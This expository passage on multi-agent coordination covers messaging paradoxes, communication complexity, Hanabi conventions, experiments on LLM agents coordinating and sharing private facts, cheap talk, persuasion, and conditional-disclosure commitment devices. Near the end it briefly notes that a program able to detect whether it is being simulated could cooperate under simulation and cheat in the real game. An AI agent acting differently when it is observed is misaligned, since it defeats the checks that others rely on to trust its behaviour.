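The result about common p-belief covers only games with a finite number of actions. Morris and Shin illustrate how it can fail when there are infinitely many, using two generals in peacetime who want to meet somewhere on a long street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end, point 0, in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end, point 1, in wet weather. The home general sees the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is wrong 5% of the time. Each general's own position affects his payoff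 only through the distance between them.

Suppose the generals start with the obvious plan of going to 0 when it looks dry and to 1 when it looks wet. On a dry day, the home general thinks there is a 5% chance that his friend will be at 1, so his best choice is 0.05. The visitor expects this and moves further towards the middle, to 0.095. Each such step reduces the distance between the dry-weather and wet-weather spots by a tenth, until the two spots are the same and the generals go to one fixed place whatever the weather. This happens with any imperfect forecast, however accurate.

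Here too, the agents fail because they keep adjusting to each other. Generals who had committed to the original plan would fail to coordinate only 5% of the time.

### When the agents share a payoff

Morris and Shin stress that the electronic mail paradox arises only when the generals have different objectives and cannot commit to a rule before they communicate. Removing either condition makes joint action possible again.

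At the original gates, A and B share a single payoff, so their objectives no longer differ. Suppose the link confirms messages automatically, B opens whenever it receives one, and A gets no confirmation during a surge. The team averages −5.4 if A opens, as before, but −9.7 if A stays shut, because B may open alone. A should therefore open even without confirmation. The same holds for any loss rate below one third.

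Whenever agents share a payoff, no agent can gain by alone breaking a rule that gives the team its highest possible average payoff, because any gain for that agent would also be a gain for the team. Keeping both gates shut is another equilibrium, but agents looking for the best joint rule would not choose it.

Morris and Shin also identify a case in which common interest is enough under any communication protocol, however badly designed. If the generals share the cost of a lone attack, and the enemy is unprepared with high enough probability, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always attack together. The probability of a joint attack is at least

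1 − δ(M + 1)

where δ is the probability that the enemy is prepared. With the gate payoffs, this is 1 − 3δ. If surges came in 99% of periods, A and B could open together at least 97% of the time under any protocol.

"Any protocol" includes one that sends no messages, so agents may appear to coordinate on a private event without a channel, but only because the event is likely beforehand. Without messages, the formula gives a positive number only if surges come in more than two thirds of periods. Above that frequency, A and B would also do better to keep both gates open all the time than to keep them shut. When surges come in one period out of ten, the formula gives −1.7 and guarantees nothing.

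### What transparency changes

Commitment is the other way out of the paradox. Morris and Shin note that even generals with different objectives could attack together with high probability if they could commit to a rule in advance. Their argument may also apply to programs that read each other's code, though they do not discuss them.

Suppose that A and B have different owners, that each owner bears its own agent's losses, and that the link confirms messages automatically. The owners submit programs that read each other before the first period. The agreed program for A opens its gate in every surge, whether or not a confirmation arrives. The agreed program for B opens its gate whenever it receives a message. Each keeps its gate shut if the other program is not the agreed one. At a 5% loss rate, A's owner averages 0.85 per period and B's owner averages 0.95. An owner who submitted anything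 else would find the other gate shut and get at most 0, so the agreed programs form a program equilibrium. The unravelling never starts, because A's program opens its gate even when no confirmation arrives, and B's program can verify this.

Transparency without commitment would not have this effect, because every step of the unravelling is a correct prediction about what the other agent will do. If A decides afresh after each missing confirmation, a B that can read A's code will see that A will back out, and B will stay shut. If B were worse at predicting A, it might open when it received the message. If A expected this and was willing to risk going ahead without a confirmation, they would do better than two perfect predictors.

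Committed programs still need the first message. Without a channel, B's program could not distinguish a surge from a quiet period, just as B could not at the original gates, so the best program for B would keep its gate shut.

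## What shared reasoning adds once agents can send messages

A message from A helps only if B can tell what it means. Suppose A can communicate only through a lamp on B's side of the reservoir, and the lamp never fails. A could light it in surges and leave it dark in quiet periods, or do the reverse. If B considers these two rules equally likely, the probability of a surge with the lamp lit is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of a quiet period with the lamp lit is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. When B sees the lamp lit, the odds of a surge are still 1 to 9, as they were before B looked, so B should stay shut.

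Let c be the probability B gives to the rule "lit means surge". B should open when the lamp is lit only if 0.1c is at least twice 0.9(1 − c), which requires c to be at least 18/19, or about 95%. B can reach that confidence by reading A's code, and the team then averages 1. The team gets 0 if B has the lamp but doesn't know the rule, or has the code but no lamp.

B could also learn the rule by watching the lamp. If it stayed dark for two periods in a row, B would be 99% sure that dark meant quiet, because quiet periods are so common. B needs to learn the rule only once but needs a new signal for every surge.

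### How few bits are enough

Shared reasoning can also make messages much shorter. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded *communication complexity*, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on what they both hold. *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* (2021) describes his model. Alice holds a string of bits x and Bob holds a string y. Both know a function F and want to compute F(x, y). They have unlimited computing power and agree on a protocol in advance. The protocol's complexity is the number of bits they exchange in the worst case.

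In Yao's model, Alice and Bob know each other's strategies but not each other's inputs. The model therefore counts the bits they must exchange even when each can predict what the other would do with any given input.

The standard example is Equality, in which Alice and Bob want to know whether their n-bit strings are the same. According to *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (2012), a protocol that uses no randomness needs n + 1 bits. Alice sends her whole string, and Bob replies with one bit to tell her whether it matches his.

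To see why nothing shorter works, take two different strings, u and v. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange the same messages when both hold u as when both hold v. They would then also exchange those messages when Alice holds u and Bob holds v, because each sees only their own string and the messages so far. They would wrongly conclude that the strings match. Each of the 2ⁿ matching pairs must therefore produce a different exchange, and the pairs that don't match must produce at least one more. Distinguishing at least 2ⁿ + 1 exchanges takes at least n + 1 bits.

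The cost falls sharply if Alice and Bob accept a small risk of error and can both see the same random bits. *Communication Complexity* (2010) describes a test that works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob read n shared random bits, which pick out about half of the positions in a string.
2. Alice counts the ones in those positions of x and sends a single *hash bit*, which tells Bob whether the count is odd or even.
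3. Bob does the same count for y and checks whether his result agrees with hers.

If the strings are equal, the results always agree. If the strings differ at some position, the random bit that includes or omits that position determines whether the results agree, whatever the other random bits are, so they agree with probability one half. After k tests with fresh random bits, Bob misses a difference with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

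For strings of 1,000 bits, the protocol without randomness requires exchanging 1,001 bits. With k = 20, Alice sends 20 bits, and the chance of missing a difference is one in 1,048,576. Alice would still send only 20 bits if the strings were a million bits long. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that the number of bits needed for a given error rate does not depend on n.

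The 20 tests use 20,000 shared random bits, which Alice and Bob could have stored before either received a string. If they are copies of one program, the bits could be in their code. The bits contain no information about x or y, but they let Bob interpret each hash bit Alice sends. Sharing them is more convenient than essential, since *Quantum Computing* (2019), a set of lecture notes, cites a theorem by Newman that shared random bits save at most an amount of communication proportional to log n. *Communication Complexity* gives an explicit method that would let parties with only private randomness do the same job by sending about 60 bits. Most of the saving over sending the whole string comes from having an agreed procedure and tolerating a tiny error.

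Alice still has to send some hash bits. If she sent none, and the strings were equally likely to match or differ, Bob could do no better than chance at telling which was the case.

### One hint for four players

In the card game Hanabi, players can learn different things from the same message. The deck has 50 cards in five suits, ranked 1 to 5, and the team has to play each suit in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see every hand except their own. A player can spend one of a small stock of tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one suit or one rank in another player's hand.

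*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts a strategy from puzzles about hats. Five people each wear a red or blue hat that only the others can see, and they guess their own colours aloud in turn. They agree that the first person will say "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. Her guess is right only half the time, but each of the other four can work out their own colour by comparing that one word with the hats they see.

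In the five-player Hanabi version, each number from 0 to 7 stands for a recommended move. Numbers 0 to 3 stand for playing the first, second, third or fourth card in a hand, and 4 to 7 stand for discarding one of them. A fixed list of priorities determines the number for any hand. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. She can communicate this remainder because there are eight kinds of hint, a rank hint or a suit hint to any of four players.

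Suppose the four numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, and the code for 6 is a suit hint to the third player on her left. The player whose number is 4 can see the other three hands, whose numbers add up to 2. He subtracts 2 from 6, gets 4, and knows he should discard his first card. The other three do the same calculation with the hands they can see.

Sending four separate recommendations would take 12 bits, three for each player, but the hint carries only three bits. Three are enough because each player already knows the other three players' recommendations and lacks only their own. The calculation doesn't use the literal content of the hint, such as "these two cards are blue". A player who didn't know the code would think the hint was about someone else's blue cards.

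Cox and colleagues simulated a million games with this strategy, and the team averaged 23.00 points out of 25. A more elaborate version, in which the numbers narrow down which card a player holds, averaged 24.68 and scored perfectly in more than three quarters of games. This version requires players to track what everyone knows, because the number for a hand may depend only on that hand and on public information. Otherwise the other players could not calculate it. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87. They followed the same simple priorities, so cheats could do better than this, but the comparison shows that the players who relied on hints lost few points by doing so.

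Players can also learn from a hint given to someone else without using a numerical code. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a move that Hanabi players call the finesse. One player sees that her neighbour holds a 1 that the team needs and that the next player holds the 2 that follows it. She gives a hint about the 2. The neighbour sees that nobody can play the 2 yet, wonders why she hinted at it, and concludes that he must hold the missing 1. He plays it and the next player plays the 2, so one hint leads to two plays. He can draw this conclusion only if he knows how she chooses her hints.

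### Sending a division of work

Language-model agents usually coordinate by writing to each other in ordinary sentences. Zhu and colleagues designed GenCoord, a protocol for pairs of agents in Minecraft, to replace most of that conversation. Each message proposes a division of work by listing the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take afterwards. In the crafting-table example, the sender might promise to hand over planks and ask its partner to craft the table and put it in a chest.

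Fixed rules then check that the two agents' plans fit together, for example that they name the same item and quantity. If the plans fit, the agents have a commitment. The sender must deliver the goods, and its partner must complete the remaining steps once the software has verified that the goods arrived.

The agents write their proposals in a compact language that both know. To find out how much this saves, Zhu and colleagues trained small models of 0.8 billion parameters to coordinate in three different formats. One was the compact language, one put the same information in JSON, a common data format that labels every field, and one was free-form conversation. They tested each on the same 128 groups of tasks and measured the costs on a separate sample of 40:

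| Format | Success | Message size (bytes) | Text generated (tokens) | Median time to agree (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact language | 128 of 128 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 2.27 |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 303.4 | 267.6 | 7.07 |
| Free-form conversation | 128 of 128 | 1,061.1 | 265.8 | 7.13 |

The free-form messages were 14 times as long as the compact ones and led to no more successes. The larger model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in all 768 trials with the compact language and in 766 with dialogue, which used about eight times as many bytes.

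Even 76 bytes is far more than the minimum. Each kind of task had two equally common assignments, so agents who shared a numbered list of them could in principle specify one with a single bit. Zhu and colleagues also tried sending only a goal and some constraints and having the receiver search for the steps. This reduced the traffic from 741 to 662 bytes, including acknowledgments, but increased the receiver's computing time from 0.065 to 2 milliseconds. A receiver that can work out more needs a shorter message, though the saving here was small.

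A further test separated the effect of the language from the effect of the facts it conveyed. One agent proposed a plan, and its partner, which alone knew who should do the crafting, accepted or made a counteroffer. With the correct reply, DeepSeek completed 419 of 480 trials (87.3%). The researchers then replaced the reply with the one that suited the opposite assignment. The agents formed 403 commitments, fulfilled every one and delivered the product to the right place. But the wrong agent did the crafting each time, so they completed the original task in none of the 480 trials.

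The agents understood the wrong reply as well as the right one. Their shared language made it easy to report who should do the crafting, but the requester could not check the report because it depended on a fact that only its partner had.

These results come from favourable conditions. Messages always arrived, the world changed only when the agents changed it, and both agents had the same list of skills. Longer, free-form conversation may be worthwhile when agents face a task that they cannot express in their compact language.

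### Signals without an agreed meaning

Agents that can send messages but follow different conventions can do very badly together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) trained agents separately, so that each learned to play only with copies of itself. In the two-player game, ten of the best averaged 20 points or more with their own copies. When they played with each other, their scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero.

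All the agents could give and receive the same hints, but they had learned to use them differently. One used certain colour hints to tell its partner to discard its fourth card, while another used colour hints to show which card to play. A hand-written program called SmartBot crashed whenever it played with the trained agents, because they made moves that its convention ruled out. A team that makes too many wrong plays scores zero, so misreading a hint can hurt the score more than ignoring it.

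Better training can reduce this problem. Hayler and colleagues report that by 2026 the best methods designed for play with unfamiliar partners scored more than 24 points at Hanabi. The strongest language models averaged about 15 when paired with other models, even with helper software and more lenient scoring.

Hanabi also demands memory and planning, which makes failures hard to diagnose. The Cat & Dog game, in which only Alice can see the animal, isolates the problem of meaning. A cat and a dog are equally likely, and the players share these rewards:

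| Player | Choice | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall so that Bob can see | −5 |
| Alice | Turn the light on or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

If both players know whether "on" means a cat or a dog, Alice can use the light and they get 10 every time. But if Bob has no idea which rule Alice is using, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he should decline and take 0.5. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, because Bob can recognise a cat without a convention. Strangers therefore do much better if Alice removes the wall than if she uses the light, even though the light is free.

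If Bob always guesses, Alice has to be more than 75% confident that he shares her convention before she uses the light. If he shares it with probability m, the light is worth 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10, which is more than 5 only if m > 0.75.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on this game in two ways. In one version, each model wrote a program that specified what both Alice and Bob would do. The researchers then let one program play both roles, or let two programs play one role each:

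| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs written separately by the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The channel was the same in every column, so the averages roughly show how much a shared convention helps. A program that plays both roles always uses the same convention for the light in both. Programs from different models scored worse than they would have if Bob had ignored the light and declined to guess. The middle column shows that having the same weights does not guarantee a shared convention, although it includes only three pairs of programs per model.

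Many programs chose their convention by alphabetical order, matching "cat" with whichever of "off" and "on" came first. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite result. The result of the alphabetical rule would also depend on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

In the other version, the models chose each move directly. Pairs of different models again scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that nothing favoured either convention but still chose "on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" was the natural signal for a dog.

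In a later round with four models, the 12 pairings of different models averaged about 2.9, though each pairing played only five games. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro always scored 5 as Alice, whichever model played Bob.

#### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Two copies of a model should be able to settle on the same convention by each choosing the one it prefers, as they could with a branch name. Gemini 3 Pro did this without any prompting, since it always took "on" to mean a cat.

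Hayler and colleagues tested the idea by telling models that the other player was an identical instance. Without being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials when playing Alice. When told, it removed the wall in only about 5% and turned the light on in the rest, whichever animal it saw. Because the light was on for both animals, Bob could not use it to tell which one Alice had seen, even if he reasoned exactly as she did.

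Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two smaller models that had nearly always removed the wall, also became less cautious. They now removed it only about half the time when they saw a dog, and as Bob they guessed more often instead of declining.

The models seem to have lacked a stable convention but assumed that a copy would share theirs. Matching a copy's action, as models often did in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, is easier. To use the light, the copies have to agree on a rule that gives each animal a different signal, although each Alice sees only one animal.

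More capable models do not always handle this better. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, up from 0%. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 6% to 11%. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored lower when it reasoned for longer, because it became more likely to hallucinate a convention.

#### Shared principles as a remedy

Developers who cannot agree on a meaning for every signal might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote such advice as a short set of principles, called a *coordination-friendly definition*, and added it to each model's instructions. Under this definition, the model should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The model checks this by considering whether a different convention would have worked equally well.

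In Cat & Dog, the advice worked completely for models that chose their moves directly. All 16 pairings of the four models scored 5 in every game. Examples of good coordination from other games helped less reliably, and some pairings still failed. Among models that wrote programs, the advice raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46.

The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. Across nine games, the advice reduced serious coordination failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The advice also made the models too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, players can discover what a signal means in an early round and use the signal from then on. Without the advice, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both averaged 50, because they spent points to reveal the answer in every round.

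Hayler and colleagues prefer this fault to relying on conventions that a partner may not share. Still, the remedy earns only 5 per game, whereas a shared convention would earn 10. The principles help agents recognise when a low-penalty signal is unreadable, but the agents must then send one with a higher penalty.

### Whether agents report what only they know

Language models that write to each other in English share a rich convention, so their messages should be easy to understand, but the models may still fail to mention the facts that matter. Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of many such studies, which found that groups spent much more time on shared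 facts than on unique ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind for language models. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one fact of its own:

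- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The agents could talk for several rounds, but nobody told them that they had different information.

In tests of 15 models, groups of instances of the same model found the right answer 30.1% of the time, while single agents that had all the facts found it 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro did best at 67.1%, but a single instance with all the facts reached 98.1%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

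In further tests on 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded only 3.7% of the time, but this rose to 92.6% when the software attached everything each agent knew to its first message. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the success rate rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they had not passed them on. Instead, they tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured.

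Telling agents that others might know different things helped, but their groups still failed most of the time. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 23.3% of the time with 15 rounds of discussion. This rose to 36.7% when the agents were told that others might know different things, and to 46.7% when they were instructed to share everything. On the same tasks, human groups succeeded 38.5% of the time, and people with all the facts succeeded 60.4% of the time.

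More discussion did not reliably help either. With 20 rounds instead of 15, GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 13.3%. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which improved the success rate by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, Li and colleagues used only a few tasks for most group sizes.

At the gates, A knows that B's instruments never change, so it can tell that B needs a report about the surge. An agent in a hidden-profile group doesn't know what the others have been told, so it has to work out that a fact in its own instructions may be missing from theirs. Instances of the same model are likely to miss this if each assumes that the others have seen what it has seen.

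A simple conversation rule recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised the success rate from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Developers can give every copy of an agent such a rule in advance.

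## Whether a report can be believed when interests differ

A message can arrive on time, in a code that B understands, and still be false. In the original gate example, A has no reason to lie because both agents share one payoff. Suppose instead that the agents have different owners. B's owner keeps the original payoffs, and A still opens its own gate in every surge. But A's owner runs a mill below B's gate and cares only about earning 1 whenever that gate is open.

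If B believed A's messages, A would report a surge in every period. B would then always open, and its owner would average −17. B should therefore ignore the messages and stay shut, which earns both owners nothing. If A reported honestly and B believed the reports, B's owner would earn 1 per period and A's owner 0.1.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything exists when both sides want the same thing. When one side's gain is the other's loss, messages are no more useful than *babbling*, which is unrelated to what the sender knows.

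Most cases lie between fully shared and fully opposed interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges its observation falls in. Suppose surges vary in height from 0 to 1, with every height equally likely. B wants to open its gate by exactly the height of the surge, and A wants B to open it by 0.1 more. If B believed A's report, A would add 0.1 to the true height. If B corrected for this, A would add more.

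A can still credibly report whether the height is above or below 0.3. B responds by opening to the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At a height of 0.3, A would like B to open by 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. At lower heights A prefers 0.15, and at greater heights it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If A wanted only 0.02 more than B, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted 0.25 more, B could learn nothing from A's report.

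### What B gains by reading A's reporting rule

Mutual transparency removes part of this problem. Suppose A's owner has to fix A's program in advance and B can read it. B can then see how A turns each sensor reading into a message. If A reports a surge exactly when its sensor shows one, B can safely open on every report.

A reporting rule can be slanted even if the receiver understands it completely. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant, although only 30% are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones.

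This investigation incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. Although she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, she is right only 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

A's owner could use the same trick. B should open if a surge is at least two-thirds likely, so A's program can report every real surge and also a false one in 1 of every 18 quiet periods. B then opens in 15% of periods instead of 10%, which raises A's owner's average from 0.1 to 0.15 and lowers B's owner's from 1 to 0. B's owner can prevent this by submitting a program that stays shut unless A's reporting rule is completely honest. A's owner then earns 0.1 with an honest program and nothing with any other.

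B also needs to know that A's messages come from the code B has read. Suppose they do with probability ρ, and otherwise come from a program that always reports a surge. B should then act on a report only if ρ is at least 17/18, or about 94%.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people respond to uncertainty about whether a sender's message follows an announced rule. The sender publicly chose a reporting rule and could privately revise it after learning the facts. The message came from the public rule with a probability that both players knew. When senders could lie, they conveyed more information as this probability rose, as the theory predicts. When they could withhold information but not lie, they conveyed less, because the public rule let them commit to withholding it.

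The theory predicted that senders would convey as much information when they could lie as when they could not, provided the public rule was certain to apply. In practice, they conveyed more when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders failed to use their ability to commit.

### A war that an inspection could prevent

States face the same problem when they bargain under the threat of war. War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to find it. They could in principle tell each other how strong they are, but each wants a good settlement and so has a reason to exaggerate. In Fearon's model, a state that does not choose its demands at random makes the same demand whatever its rival announces, as long as the rival loses nothing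 by making the announcement.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States can make their warnings more credible by taking steps that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon notes that this can raise the risk of war.

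Proving the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe an announcement alone, and Japan could have spoiled its plan of attack by revealing it as proof.

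*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) combines these two difficulties in one example, adapted from a bargaining model in Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1. If country 2 refuses, they fight, and the winner takes the whole territory.

Suppose that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects a payoff of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These are the lowest offers each would accept. Country 1 does not know which kind it faces, but thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

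| Country 1's offer | If country 2 is weak (80%) | If country 2 is strong (20%) | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Country 2 accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.8 | They fight, and country 1 expects 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | Country 2 accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.3 | Country 2 accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.3 | 0.30 |

Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. By Slantchev and Tarar's formula, the high offer is better only if the probability that country 2 is strong exceeds

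(0.8 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 5/7

or about 71%. The war is wasteful, since any share between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave both sides better off than fighting. But country 2 cannot get such a share by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country would make the same announcement.

An inspection could solve the problem if it showed only the strength of country 2's army. If country 2 were strong, it would invite the inspectors, and country 1 would offer it 0.7. Country 1 would take a refusal as proof of weakness, so it would learn the truth either way. This is a case of *verifiable disclosure*, where agents can withhold information but cannot lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains.

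In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, however, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences. Without an inspection, country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two equally likely places. Suppose that a sneak attack on the right place raises country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lowers country 2's by 0.15, while an attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 would not attack without an inspection, because guessing would lower its payoff by 0.025 on average, but it would attack after one.

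A strong country 2 that let the inspectors in would therefore get 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, less than the 0.7 it expects from war, so it refuses. Because a weak country 2 also refuses, country 1 learns nothing from the refusal and still makes the low offer.

### Disclosing only to those who commit

The ability to make binding commitments does not solve this problem by itself. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, studied players who have private information and can make their actions depend on one another's commitments. A *folk theorem* describes all the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. In Forges's theorem, they are the payoffs that meet three conditions:

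- **Feasible:** some joint plan produces them. The plan can depend on every player's private information and on shared random numbers.
- **Interim individually rational:** each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimise its payoff.
- **Incentive compatible:** no player would gain if the plan treated it as having different private information.

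Incentive compatibility is necessary because Forges's players can claim to have any information they like. In the war example, a weak country would claim to be strong whenever strong countries got a larger share. An agreement that always kept the peace would therefore have to give both kinds of country the same share. A strong country would not settle for much less than 0.7, which would leave country 1 with little more than 0.3. Country 1 could get 0.5 on average by fighting every time, so no such agreement is possible.

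DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this condition by letting players prove what they know. In their framework, a player's *type* is its private information, such as country 2's strength and the location of its weak point. After learning its type, each player submits a *device* with two functions. One determines which other players learn the player's type, and the other determines the player's action. Both can depend on the devices that the other players submit, and the action can also depend on the types that other players disclose and on a shared random signal.

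Their folk theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The proof that players can reach any such payoffs works as follows:

1. The players settle on a joint plan and a list of devices, one for each player.
2. If everyone submits the device on the list, the devices disclose all the types to all the players and carry out the plan.
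3. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose their types to each other but not to that player. They then act together to minimise its payoff.
4. Because the plan's payoffs are interim individually rational, that player expects to get no more than it would have got from the plan. No player therefore gains by switching devices.

The secrecy in step 3 is essential, because a player who knew the others' types might avoid the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an earlier proposal by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes used devices that disclosed private information unconditionally. This left players who tried to punish a deviator open to exploitation, so the devices could sustain fewer outcomes.

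*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows how such devices prevent the war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 keeps 0.2 instead of 0.1.

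These terms lower country 1's average from 0.66 to 0.60, because it also has to give a weak country 0.3 instead of 0.2. It accepts them because country 2's device would otherwise reject every offer, and constant fighting would earn country 1 only 0.50. The theorem also allows terms that country 1 would prefer. If a strong country gets 0.8 and a weak one gets 0.2, country 1 averages 0.68, and nobody does worse than they would without inspections.

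Conditional disclosure can also help when there is no weak point to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider an auction in which two firms both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm privately values the prize between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, even though both could prove it. A firm that values the prize at 0.6 bids 0.18 and gains 0.18 on average. If both firms agreed to disclose their values and have the one with the lower value bid nothing, the same firm could win with a tiny bid whenever its value was higher, and would gain almost 0.36 on average.

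### Programs that disclose to each other

The devices in the proof recognise each other by checking a fixed list, which makes them as fragile as the copy-only program in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that assessed others by their behaviour would be more flexible, but its reasoning could be circular. It should disclose its type only to programs that will keep the agreement, but those programs may need that disclosure before they can do so.

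DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by extending the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program, *ϵGroundedFairSIRBot*, simulates the other programs, which may simulate it in turn. All simulations at the same depth see the same random draw, which is "low" with a small probability ε. The program makes two decisions:

- **Whether to disclose:** If the draw is low, it discloses its type to everyone immediately. Otherwise it simulates the others and discloses to those that would disclose to it and keep the agreement. If someone has broken the agreement, it also discloses to programs that would help punish the offender.
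- **How to act:** It checks whether all the others would disclose their types, and punishes them if not. If they would, it keeps the agreement immediately when the draw is low. Otherwise it keeps the agreement only if its simulations show that the others would too.

Two low draws in a row end the chain, because the programs at that depth disclose their types and keep the agreement without waiting for further simulations. Cooperation then passes back up the chain to the original programs, as with the ε-grounded FairBot. To make sure the process ends even when another player submits an unfamiliar program, ϵGroundedFairSIRBot sometimes cuts off that program's own simulations, so it occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

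The programs cannot detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations. If they could, a program could cooperate when simulated and then cheat in the real game.

Unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. If the largest possible payoff is u, a player who switches to another program can gain at most

u × [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

If u is 1, this limit is 0.23 when ε is 10% and 0.02 when ε is 1%. But a smaller ε makes the chains longer. Getting two low draws in a row takes 110 draws on average when ε is 10%, and 10,100 when it is 1%. The number of program calls can also grow exponentially with depth, so the process may be impractical to run even though it provably ends.

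### The channel inside the theorem

The framework behind these results includes a disclosure step between submitting the devices and acting, so the results don't show that agents can use each other's private information just by reading each other's code. If a device discloses a player's type, the recipient learns it, and the framework rules out false disclosures. In the war example, this step is the inspection, which is a channel because the inspectors would see something different if the army were weak. The devices determine when this channel opens, but they cannot replace it, just as committed programs at the gates still need A's message.

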